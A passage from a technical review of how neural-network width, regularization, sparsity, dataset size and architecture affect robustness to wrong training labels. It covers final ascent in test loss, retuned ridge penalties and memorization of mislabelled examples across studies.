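More data weakened the effect. With 60% label noise and a weight decay of 0.001, models trained on a twentieth of the data showed a final ascent, but models trained on half of MNIST or a fifth of CIFAR-10 did not. ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

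Noise alone does not easily explain these results. ResNet-34s trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.001 had a final ascent at 20% noise when trained for 1,000 epochs with squared-error loss, but none at 60% noise when trained for 500 epochs with cross-entropy. Either the loss function or the length of training seems to matter more than tripling the noise rate, but it is unclear which, because Xue and colleagues did not vary them separately.

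They also looked for signs that wider networks learn rougher functions when labels are wrong. In small convolutional networks trained to tell dogs from airplanes, they measured how far the first layer's bias terms (constants added to its outputs) moved during training. Bias terms tend to move further when a network fits a more complex function. The distance shrank with width when the labels were correct and grew with width when 40% were wrong. An upper bound on how sharply the output can change with the input followed the same pattern. This goes against the idea that large networks tend to learn simple functions and so fit wrong labels with little damage, though the measures are indirect and the networks separated only two classes.

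### Regularization makes the rise steeper

Regularization lowers the loss most in networks of intermediate width, which makes the final ascent more pronounced. On a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the loss of ResNet-34s followed a double-descent curve at a weight decay of 0.0005 but had a final ascent at 0.001.

The formula for the simple network has the same property. Raising $\lambda_0$ from 0.05 to 0.5 at $\kappa = 0.64$ lowers the minimum risk from 0.548 to about 0.455 and moves the minimum from $\gamma = 1.2$ to about $\gamma = 2$. The risk of very wide networks still approaches 0.64, because any fixed penalty eventually becomes negligible as width grows. So stronger regularization increases both the best width and the amount by which risk rises far beyond that width.

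Training methods designed for noisy labels had a similar effect. Xue and colleagues tested two of them. Early-learning regularization (ELR), introduced by Liu and colleagues, encourages a network to stay close to its own earlier predictions. DivideMix discards labels that are probably wrong and uses those images as unlabelled data. With ELR, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% symmetric noise, whereas without it they had not seen one even at 60% noise on a fifth of the data. They explain this by treating robust methods as very strong regularization, and they expect other robust methods, which they did not test, to have the same effect.

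Poor tuning may explain some of the rise. At every width, Xue and colleagues used the settings that the inventors of ELR and DivideMix had chosen. Settings that work well for a ResNet-34 of standard width may work badly for a much wider one.

### Wide but sparse networks

Xue and colleagues also varied density, by choosing some of the weights at random before training and holding them at zero throughout.

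Their Theorem 3.2 adds a layer to the simple network and shows that training only a fraction $\alpha$ of the weights (the density) has exactly the same effect as dividing the ridge penalty $\lambda_0$ by $\alpha$. Training 10% of the weights therefore has the effect of multiplying the penalty by ten. At $\gamma = 2$ and $\kappa = 0.64$, this lowers the risk from 0.588 to 0.455.

Wide networks gain the most from sparsity, but they need a lot of it. A network with $\gamma = 10$ and 10% density has as many trained weights as a dense one with $\gamma = 1$, but a slightly higher risk (0.578 compared with 0.566). At 1% density its risk falls to 0.40, lower than that of any dense network at the same penalty. When Xue and colleagues held the number of trained weights constant and spread them over wider networks, the loss fell with width without noise, but at $\kappa = 0.64$ it rose or followed a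 U-shape.

The experiments with trained networks mostly agree. Training a larger fraction of the weights (a higher density) lowered test loss on MNIST with clean labels and on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. With 50% noise on MNIST or 40% on CIFAR-10, an intermediate density was best. In experiments that varied both width and density, wide networks with very low density had the lowest losses.

They also tested density with the InceptionResNet-v2 architecture on Red Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs whose wrong labels come from web searches. They planned to use versions with 40% and 80% noise, but many mislabelled images had dead links or corrupted files, so the actual noise levels were about 29% and 71%. An intermediate density gave the lowest loss at both levels. This is their only evidence from real label errors, and it covers only density because width is hard to vary in this architecture.

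Sparsity also had a benefit in trained networks that the theorem does not predict. Xue and colleagues compared lowering the density of a ResNet-34 with raising its weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, and the best density gave a lower loss than the best weight decay. Randomly removing weights takes very little compute, and they suggest comparing more elaborate methods for handling noisy labels against it.

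### Retuning the penalty at each width

The main weakness of the argument is that the ridge penalty stays the same as the network grows. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) instead chose the best penalty for each model size. They studied linear regression on randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional input, where the number of directions is the model's size. The part of the true pattern outside those directions acts as additional label noise, and this part shrinks as the model grows. They proved that with the best penalty, the expected test error never increases with model size, for any noise level and any number of examples, provided that the inputs vary equally in all directions.

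*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for random-feature models in general, including those in which some input directions matter much more than others. With the best ridge penalty, adding features or examples can only lower the expected error, whatever the level of label noise, so an infinitely wide model is best. The proof relies on a formula for the test error, derived without full rigour by assuming that the features behave like normally distributed variables. The formula closely matched the paper's experiments, which included random features of CIFAR-10 images.

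This applies to the network in Theorem 3.1. With the best $\lambda_0$ for each width at $\kappa = 0.64$, the risk is 0.72 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.54 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.45 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.40 at $\gamma = 10$, and it approaches 0.39 as the network widens, so the final ascent disappears. The best $\lambda_0$ is about 0.26 at $\gamma = 1$ and 5.8 at $\gamma = 10$. For very wide networks it is $\kappa\gamma$, so the penalty has to grow in proportion to width. Wide, sparse networks have an advantage for the same reason, since lowering the density raises the effective penalty.

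Xue and colleagues knew of the 2020 paper but describe it as addressing a different phenomenon, the removal of the double-descent peak. In their simple model, though, retuning the regularization also removes the final ascent. The theorem shows that widening a network without adjusting its regularization can do harm, which is weaker than showing that large networks are worse.

Whether retuning would work in real neural networks is much less clear. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with several levels of weight decay. With the best weight decay for each width, test error was "largely monotonic", and no single value was best for all widths. But they added no label noise, since they chose this setting because it shows double descent without any. They also measured test error rather than test loss, so they did not test whether retuning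 would remove a final ascent caused by wrong labels. The finding that density can work better than weight decay also suggests that ordinary weight decay may not be the right thing to tune.

The proofs also assume that the noise is the same for every input. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample where the noise varies. In 98% of cases the input points in one direction and the label is always 1. In the other 2% it points in another direction and the label is randomly 20 or −20. Ridge regression applies one penalty to both directions, but the clean direction needs a small penalty and the noisy one a large penalty. Even with the best single penalty, the expected error is higher with two training examples than with one. The example is about adding data rather than parameters, but human label errors also cluster on certain inputs, so a guarantee that assumes uniform noise may not cover them.

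### Evidence from other networks

*TPV* (2025), named for test prediction variance, directly measures how much label noise changes a network's test predictions. It reports that, contrary to Theorem 3.1, both this variance and clean test loss fell as networks became wider. Its explanation is that a wide network can fit any pattern of training labels, including the noise, with small changes to its weights. One of its experiments fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their numerical targets. This is mild compared with replacing a fifth of the labels, and the networks had many more parameters than they needed. The result resembles the simulations of Xue and colleagues with few examples per dimension and a weak penalty, in which the noise variance eventually fell.

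*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) widens a ResNet-18 from 1 to 32 times its base width on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% of the labels replaced at random and the same training recipe at every width. It splits test error into two parts. The first, the errors a separate decoder makes when it reads the class from the network's features, falls steadily with width. The second, the disagreement between that decoder and the network's own answers, peaks near the interpolation threshold. The result is double descent with no final ascent, although the recipe was fixed. This doesn't conflict with the results of Xue and colleagues, who also saw no final ascent on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% symmetric noise with a weight decay of 0.0005.

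Some support comes from autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs and need no labels. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports a final ascent on artificial data when every training sample was noisy, and also on measurements of gene activity in single cells. However, the noise is in the inputs, and the paper presents a connection with the label-noise result only as a possibility.

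### Test loss and test accuracy

The theory and most of the main results of Xue and colleagues concern test loss, and the final ascent is a rise in that loss. Loss depends on a network's confidence as well as on whether its answers are right. Suppose two networks misclassify the same 20% of test photographs. On those photographs, the first gives the true class a probability of 0.1, for a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 each, and the second gives it 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 each. The networks are equally accurate, but the mistakes add three times as much to the second network's average loss. A wide network that made the same mistakes as a narrower one, but more confidently, would show a final ascent without being less accurate.

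Conversely, test loss can improve with model size while test accuracy stops improving. In the modular-arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, test loss was lower above the interpolation threshold, but some models' test accuracy plateaued as they grew.

A rise in loss matters to anyone who needs calibrated probabilities, but accuracy matters more to those who use only the top answer. Xue and colleagues leave most of their accuracy curves to an appendix. The accuracy results do support their claim about density, since the sparsest networks in the joint experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also the most accurate.

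### Training from scratch

All of the width experiments by Xue and colleagues train networks from random weights, so the networks have to learn their features from noisy labels. Their theory uses features that are never trained. It also assumes that the true pattern is spread evenly across every input direction, which is an unfavourable case because any penalty that suppresses noise in a direction suppresses the true pattern there equally.

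Pretraining could change this. If the true pattern lies in a few strong directions and the other directions carry only noise, a moderate penalty lets the network learn nearly all of the pattern and very little of the noise. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, for instance, the network fits 99% of the part of the labels that lies along a direction of strength 100, but only 9% along a direction of strength 0.1. The harm from label noise would then depend mainly on the number of strong directions, which need not be larger in a wider pretrained network.

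## The view that data and task matter more than size

Researchers who hold this view think model size is mostly a proxy for other variables. Developers usually give large models more training data and choose architectures that suit the task, and either could reduce the harm from wrong labels even without extra parameters.

### Wrong labels as a shortage of data

Suppose there are two classes and each label has an independent probability $\eta$ of being flipped. At a flip rate of 40%, about 60 of every 100 labels are right and 40 are wrong. The wrong labels cancel 40 of the right ones, leaving a net 20, a fifth of what clean labels would give. In general, label noise multiplies the signal by $1-2\eta$. The random fluctuation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a signal five times weaker takes 25 times as many labels.

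*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) applies this to decision trees, which sort examples into groups and predict each group's majority label. Let $\rho$ be the margin of that majority, meaning the share of positive examples minus the share of negative ones under correct labels. The majority vote comes out right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the group contains

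$$n \ge \frac{2}{\rho^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

examples. For a group that is 60% positive ($\rho = 0.2$) and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 150 examples with clean labels, 420 with 20% flips and 3,750 with 40% flips. The bound is loose, but the factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ recurs throughout the theory. It is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels carry no information and no number of them is enough.

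The same factor applies to classifiers in general. If a classifier makes errors on a share $e$ of examples, it disagrees with a share $\eta + (1-2\eta)e$ of the noisy labels. Two classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% therefore disagree with 41% and 42% of the labels when 40% are flipped. The better one still comes out ahead, a property that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls hypothesis-ordering preservation, but the gap has shrunk from five points to one. Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of random flips, showed that picking the rule most consistent with the labels is enough as long as fewer than half of them are wrong. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the number of labels needed for an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ as on the order of

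$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\,(1-2\eta)^2},$$

where $d$ measures how rich the set of available rules is. Without noise, the factor $(1-2\eta)^2$ disappears.

Model size enters the formula through $d$, and noise through a separate factor. A richer model needs more labels, but noise multiplies the number needed by the same amount for every model, as the third view holds. The formula is an upper bound, though, and is of little use for a network that can fit any labelling of its training set. Such a network can fit the noisy labels perfectly, so choosing the most consistent rule no longer averages out the errors.

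### Correct labels outnumbered 100 to 1

The early evidence that neural networks do average errors out comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. Most earlier experiments replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correctly labelled examples and added $\alpha$ randomly labelled ones for each of them. Their best results were:

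| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer ResNet | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

At 100 to 1 on MNIST, only about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 by pure chance.

This tolerance takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels, clean and random, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23-fold. The sample-cost formula predicts a similar increase. With $\alpha$ random labels per clean one, the signal strength is the share of clean labels, $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total should grow as $(1+\alpha)^2$, or about 21-fold here.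 Past the critical amount, more data barely improved accuracy.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the averaging to how networks train. Each update uses the average gradient (the direction of change that would reduce the loss) over a batch of examples. Gradients from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point the same way. They found that larger batches made a small convolutional network more robust on MNIST. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, the network's accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

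*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* compared gradients from correct and corrupted examples in an untrained GPT-2 language model, after replacing some of the words it had to predict with random ones. Gradients from correct examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and those from corrupted examples about 0.001. Doubling the batch from four to eight examples, with half the targets corrupted, strengthened the correct signal by 88% but the noise by only 45%.

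Some of Rolnick and colleagues' results also support the first view. With the data held fixed, larger networks tended to lose accuracy more slowly. On MNIST with 100 random labels per clean one, the accuracy of a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to about 40%, while deeper networks held up better and the convolutional network did best. But these networks differ in architecture as well as size. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image, so the most robust network did not necessarily have the most parameters.

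### The same network on three sizes of dataset

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* holds the network fixed and changes the amount of data. It trains ViT-Base, which has 86 million parameters, from random weights on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on subsets of 10 and 100 classes. It also trains a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets. The noise is symmetric:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 50% wrong | Drop in points |
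|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 85.4% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 61.7% | 17.3 |
| ViT-Base, 10 ImageNet classes | 62.3% | 50.8% | 11.5 |
| ViT-Base, 100 ImageNet classes | 64.5% | 45.9% | 18.6 |
| ViT-Base, all of ImageNet | 73.8% | 74.8% | −1.0 |

The last three rows are the best evidence for the third view, because a network of the same size goes from fragile to robust as its dataset grows. According to the paper, 1.28 million images contain enough correct information to overwhelm the random errors.

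The paper attributes the one-point gain on full ImageNet to extra compute, so the gain does not mean that wrong labels help. The experiment lengthened training as noise increased, from 300 epochs with clean labels to 600 with 50% wrong, to keep the number of correct labels the network saw constant. The paper also tested a fixed training budget, in which wrong labels took the place of correct ones. Test accuracy then fell steadily, from 73.8% with clean labels to 72.3% with 23% wrong and 71.1% with 50% wrong. The extra training therefore added 3.7 points at the highest noise level, turning a 2.7-point loss into a one-point gain. That loss is still far smaller than the drops on the subsets, although those had the longer training. The paper does not report a clean run of 600 epochs, which would show how much the noise reduced accuracy at the longer length.

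The number of classes also grows with the number of images, which makes it hard to credit the result to data quantity alone. With half the labels wrong, each wrong class receives about 5.6% of a class's labels when there are ten classes and 0.05% when there are a thousand, so the correct class stands out more. By the paper's measure, 50% noise destroys 78% of the information in the labels with 10 classes, 65% with 100 and 60% with 1,000. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, since the network lost more accuracy on 100 classes than on 10. But the experiment did not separate the number of classes from the size of the dataset, as the paper acknowledges.

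The other is how the experiment generates errors. The published procedure appears to draw a new random label each time an image comes up. Over 600 epochs with 50% noise, the network would then see each image about 300 times with its correct label and less than once with any particular wrong one. With no fixed errors to memorize, the test would be much easier than learning from a dataset whose errors are fixed. But the reported training accuracy in the fixed-budget run with 50% noise was 66.9%, and no network could match more than about half of freshly drawn labels. Either training accuracy was measured against the true labels, or the errors were fixed and the network memorized some of them.

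### A text classifier with labels written by a language model

Data quantity also matters when fine-tuning a pretrained model, at least in the one case that Khan and Misri (2026) examine in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their model, Laya, reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives a probability for each option. A large language model wrote all 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. Laya scored 69.4% before fine-tuning and 86.9% after training on the full set with clean labels.

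When wrong labels were chosen at random, Laya lost 0.2 points at a noise rate of 10%, 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. The loss at 10% was within the margin of error. The loss also depended on the amount of data. At 20% noise, it rose from 3.4 to 5.6 points when Laya trained on half of the examples instead of all of them.

Khan and Misri express these losses as the size of the clean training set that would give the same accuracy. With 20% random errors, the full set was equivalent to about 1,098 clean examples, or 39% of its size, and the half set to 34%. The binary formula gives $(1-0.4)^2$, or 36%.

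Noise does act like a loss of data, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the size of the loss depends on which wrong answers the errors produce. At 40% noise the formula predicts that the full set is worth only 4% of its size in clean data, but on the learning curve for clean labels, the measured accuracy of 78.1% corresponds to about 440 examples, or 16%. Most of the questions have between three and twelve options, so random errors spread across the wrong options and do less harm than flips between two classes. When every error went to the option that models trained on clean labels most often confuse with the right one, 20% noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and left the full set worth only 16% of its size.

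The study fine-tunes only one encoder, ModernBERT-large, which has about 395 million parameters. The only other model is a logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences, which lost 6.9 points at 20% random noise and 19.5 at 40%, about twice as much as Laya. The two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting only once, and they say their results are not evidence about human labels.

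### Fit between architecture and task

The second variable is how well a network's design suits the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, measure this by the number of examples a network needs. They split the network into modules and the function it has to learn into matching parts, then count the examples each module needs to learn its part. The largest count is the network's alignment with the task, so a smaller number means a better fit.

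Li and colleagues hypothesize that a network learns useful features despite wrong labels if it is well aligned with the target function, which gives the correct labels, and loses those features if it is better aligned with the noise function, which gives the wrong ones. They prove a limited version for cases where the same underlying features determine both the correct and the wrong labels, as when errors depend only on the true class.

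To test this, they train a network on noisy labels, freeze it, and train a linear readout (a single linear layer) on its features using a small set of clean labels, 10% of the data in the image experiments. The readout's test performance shows what the network has learned about the true classes, even if the network's own predictions are poor.

Their clearest test uses graphs, which are nodes joined by edges, because they can work out which network design suits which function on graphs. The correct label was the largest feature value on any node, and the wrong label was the largest number of edges at any node. They trained three graph networks, two with designs better suited to the correct labels and one with a design better suited to the wrong labels. All three had large test errors at high noise rates. A linear readout cut the errors of the first two by factors of about 10 and 1,000, but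 it barely helped the third.

For images, Li and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a plain fully connected one, which has no built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the convolutional network's features were more predictive at most noise rates. The researchers then painted one pixel of each CIFAR-10 image pink and made its position the correct label, a task the fully connected network could learn from far fewer examples. When 75% of the labels were wrong and gave the class of the photographed object, the fully connected network's own test accuracy was 60%, against 27% for the convolutional network. The convolutional network's design suits object recognition, which helped it learn the wrong labels.

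Ordinary accuracy and linear readout accuracy can rank networks differently. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, the fully connected network reached 32.5% accuracy after standard training, and an 18-layer ResNet reached 27.3%. After training with DivideMix, a linear readout reached 38.8% on the fully connected network and 93.5% on the ResNet. Which network counts as more robust depends on whether some clean labels are available after training.

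Li and colleagues compare kinds of network, not sizes of one kind, so alignment may explain differences between, say, a perceptron and a ResNet. It is less useful for predicting results on a new task. Nobody can write down the target function for photographs and split it into parts, so the argument that convolutional networks fit photographs rests on the networks' resemblance to human vision and their known success.

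### What happens when data and model grow together

Alignment determines how many clean labels a network needs, and noise multiplies that number, so the outcome depends on whether the dataset is large enough to supply the extra labels. If this is right, training on a noisy dataset is like training on a smaller clean one, and noise does little harm wherever the clean learning curve is already flat.

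Suppose a model's error falls with the square root of the number of labels, and 20% of binary labels are flipped. The noisy dataset is then as useful as a clean one 36% of its size, so the error is 1.67 times as high as with clean labels at any dataset size. A small model with a clean error of 12% would have a noisy error of 20%. If a developer then enlarges both the model and the dataset sixteenfold, and only the data matter, the errors fall to 3% and 5%. The accuracy drop shrinks from 8 points to 2, which could be wrongly credited to the larger model, but the ratio between the errors stays the same.

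The view therefore predicts that the drop shrinks when data grow along with the model and stays about the same when only the model grows. The final-ascent experiments of Xue and colleagues fit the first prediction, since the rise in loss weakened as they added data. But width also changed the loss on a fixed dataset, which does not fit the second prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found double descent when they widened networks on a fixed dataset. Alignment could account for these effects only if width changed the number of examples a network needs, which Li and colleagues did not test.

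More data may also fail to help a model that memorizes. If parameters and examples grow in proportion, the error floor that Wen and colleagues proved for linear classifiers remains no matter how large the dataset gets. The formula for how many extra examples label noise requires therefore applies to models that average over their labels, and whether a large network does so depends partly on when training stops.

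Finally, more data does not correct label errors when a wrong label is at least as common as the correct one. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* repeated its CIFAR-10 experiment with circular noise, which changes each corrupted label to the next class. At 50% noise, the correct label and the next one are equally common, so no signal separates them. Accuracy fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% when the same share of errors was spread at random.

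## How much and how fast larger models memorize wrong labels

The three views differ first on what a larger model does with its extra capacity. If it fits wrong labels that a smaller model couldn't, robustness should fall with size. If the smaller model already fits them all, extra capacity can only change how and how soon the model fits them.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and others trained networks to fit random labels perfectly without changing the training settings. Once the networks began to fit the labels, they finished quickly. As the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 neared 100%, test error approached 90%, the error of random guessing.

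How much noise a network fits also depends on regularization and the training data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* reports that well-tuned regularization, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), made networks fit noise less well without hurting their performance on real data. It concludes that capacity measures that ignore the data are unlikely to explain how well networks generalize, because the data help determine how much a network memorizes.

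### The width needed to fit random labels

Attri and Guth measured how much of a network's capacity random labels take up. Their base network has three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels, followed by a layer of 256 units. They trained it at eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and stopped each run when the network had fitted every label or after 100 epochs.

The width a network needs to fit all $n$ photographs grows roughly as a power of $n$. For random labels the exponent was about 0.4, so sixteen times as many photographs need about three times the width, or about nine times as many weights. For correct labels the exponent was between 0.2 and 0.4, and networks of many different widths could fit them. Networks needed the most width when random pixels replaced the photographs, with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7.

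These figures come from one run per setting, and the border depends on the limit of 100 epochs, so a network that would have fitted everything by epoch 150 counts as too small. Attri and Guth also used either all correct or all random labels, while a real noisy dataset mixes the two. If the slope held for mixtures, fitting the 10,000 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 at 20% noise would take only about half the width needed for 50,000 random labels. Widening a network beyond that point could not increase the number of wrong labels it memorized, because it would already fit them all.

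A network that has memorized random labels classifies new photographs almost arbitrarily. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different starting weights. All 20 agreed on the training photographs, but on test photographs they became increasingly confident while disagreeing with one another. This kind of harm is easy to remove by averaging the networks' predictions, which fits the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that voting among networks helps most near the interpolation threshold. But these networks had no true pattern to learn, so the test cannot show how much memorized errors damage a pattern that a network has also learned.

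### How soon networks fit wrong labels

Attri and Guth also timed memorization, by recording the first epoch at which a network fitted 95% of its training labels. They did this for networks of four times the base width, and the times followed the formula

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

Because $t_{95}$ is measured in epochs, it is also the number of times the network has to train on each photograph. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, $b$ was about 75,000 for every kind of label, while $a$ was about 10.3 for correct labels and 34.7 for random ones. The formula gives 34 epochs for correct labels and 59 for random ones on the smallest dataset, and 12 and 36 on the full dataset.

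It is odd that each random label is quicker to memorize when there are more photographs, since one random label gives no information about another. Part of the reason may be that learning has a fixed start-up period. Attri and Guth used batches of 108 photographs, so $b/n$ epochs is about 700 updates whatever the size of the dataset. But the times also fell as the dataset grew when they scaled the batch size and learning rate up with the data, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. They do not claim to have found the mechanism.

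Early stopping could help in the period between $a = 10.3$ and $a = 34.7$. Settling the argument about size would require knowing whether that period lengthens or shortens as networks grow, but Attri and Guth fitted the formula at only one width.

Evidence on memorization speed and model size comes mostly from language models. For *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized if the model's top prediction for it, given the surrounding training text, was correct. Larger models needed to see the text fewer times to memorize 90% of it. They were still faster when all sizes shared one learning rate, so the learning rate did not explain the advantage. Larger models also memorized faster on a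 corpus of 39 billion tokens, where the researchers counted updates instead of passes through the text.

In one exception, where models had to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, smaller models memorized the first 60% or so of the text faster, but larger models overtook them later.

Larger models had also memorized more by the time they began to overfit, meaning the first epoch at which their predictions on held-out text got worse. They forgot less, too. Tirumala and colleagues interrupted training to show a model some held-out text once, then resumed training on the original data. The model quickly forgot much of the new text, but the share it kept levelled off, at a higher level for larger models.

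This definition of memorization counts a correct prediction of "States" after "United" even if the model would have made it without seeing that document. Larger models predict text better in general, so some of their apparent speed at memorizing must be ordinary learning. The text also contained no deliberately wrong labels.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* studied networks trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 113, with some of the labels wrong. Each network had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units and trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums. Larger networks reached high training accuracy sooner, on both correct and wrong labels. At the start of training, networks of every size fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, the reverse of early learning, in which correct labels are fitted first. The paper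 attributes this to using the whole training set for each update, which can give each of the few wrongly labelled examples a stronger push than each of the many correct ones. With small batches, the push towards any particular wrong label is less steady, so the effect should weaken or vanish.

The paper also claims to find this reversed order on MNIST, but its results don't support the claim. With 5% noise, after one epoch the network gave the recorded label for 10.87% of the mislabelled digits and 2.86% of the correctly labelled ones. A network that got 97.14% of digits wrong and had learned nothing about the wrong labels would match about 10.8% of them, because each wrong answer has a one-in-nine chance of matching a wrong label drawn evenly from the other nine classes. By the second epoch the network fitted 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones, which is again about what chance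 would give. Chance can't explain the result in the arithmetic task, where there are 112 wrong answers to choose from.

How quickly a network memorizes a wrong label also depends on what it has already learned. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained two copies of an image network on CIFAR-10, one with clean labels and the other with 50% label noise, and then trained both on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The first copy, which had a test accuracy of 95%, took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while the second, at 58%, took two. The copies were the same size, so this is not direct evidence about scale, but it suggests that size has two opposing effects. A larger network fits anything faster, but if it has learned better features, it may take longer to fit a label that contradicts them.

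### Separating memorization from good prediction

To find out how much of a larger model's advantage is really memorization, one has to subtract what the model would have predicted anyway. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, did this for Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which compares how a treated group and an untreated group change over the same period:

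$$\text{memorization} = \big[Y_c(g) - Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[Y_c(\infty) - Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

Here $Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood that the model at step $c$ gives to text it trained on at step $g$ (higher is better), and $g = \infty$ marks held-out text that it never trained on. Suppose a batch's average log-likelihood rises from −5,000 to −4,960 after the model trains on it, while that of held-out text rises from −5,000 to −4,980. General improvement accounts for 20 points of the batch's 40-point gain, and memorization accounts for the other 20.

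Memorization measured this way was still stronger in larger models, and it lasted longer. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorization. In the others, memorization faded and then levelled off after about 25,000 training steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorized the most recently seen text most strongly, and Lesci and colleagues could not detect any memorization of much of the earlier text. They suspect this is because the learning rate is high early in training, so later updates overwrite earlier ones.

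If wrong labels behave like ordinary text, a small model should retain little of a wrong label that appears once early in training, and a large model should retain more. The study did not test this. Its result is also an average over all text, so a few wrong labels could easily behave differently.

### Which labels larger networks memorize more

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated a memorization score for each example, using the method of *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. For each network size, they trained 400 copies, each on a random 70% of the data, then compared the copies trained on a given image with those that were not.

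On CIFAR-100, the average score rose as ResNets grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. Beyond 20 layers, the networks already fitted nearly every photograph they were trained on, so accuracy on those photographs could hardly rise, while accuracy on photographs left out of training kept rising. On ImageNet, where none of the five sizes of MobileNet fitted the whole training set, the average score rose with every increase in size.

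The average hides very different behaviour. As networks grew, more photographs had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 photographs by how the score changed with depth, ignoring small changes:

| Change in score as depth grows | Ignoring changes under 0.05 | Ignoring changes under 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
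| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models memorize most examples less. Even including photographs whose score rises and then falls, the total is 46% under the stricter threshold and 29% under the looser one.

Lukasik and colleagues looked at the photographs whose memorization scores rose with network size and found that many had a wrong label or showed more than one thing, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. Photographs whose scores fell were hard but correctly labelled. So larger networks seem to memorize labelling errors more and difficult examples less. This conclusion comes from looking at examples, since the experiment didn't add any wrong labels.

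A higher score on a wrong label isn't necessarily a bad sign. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled as a dog. A small network trained on it fits the label in 70% of runs, and would have called the cat a dog in 10% of runs without having seen the photograph. Its score is the difference, 0.60. A large network fits the label every time, and would have called the cat a dog in only 2% of runs without having seen it, so its score is 0.98. Part of the increase comes from the large network being better at recognizing cats. The first view needs a network that fits the error and would otherwise have got the photograph right. But the score covers only the mislabelled photograph and doesn't measure any damage to the network's predictions for other cats.

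Lukasik and colleagues also trained small networks on a larger network's outputs instead of the labels, a technique called distillation. A 32-layer network taught by a 110-layer network memorized less and generalized better than the same network trained on the labels. Of the photographs it memorized less, 97% were ones whose memorization scores rise with network depth, so a small network can generalize well without memorizing most of the labels that take a large network to memorize.

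### A correct rule underneath the wrong labels

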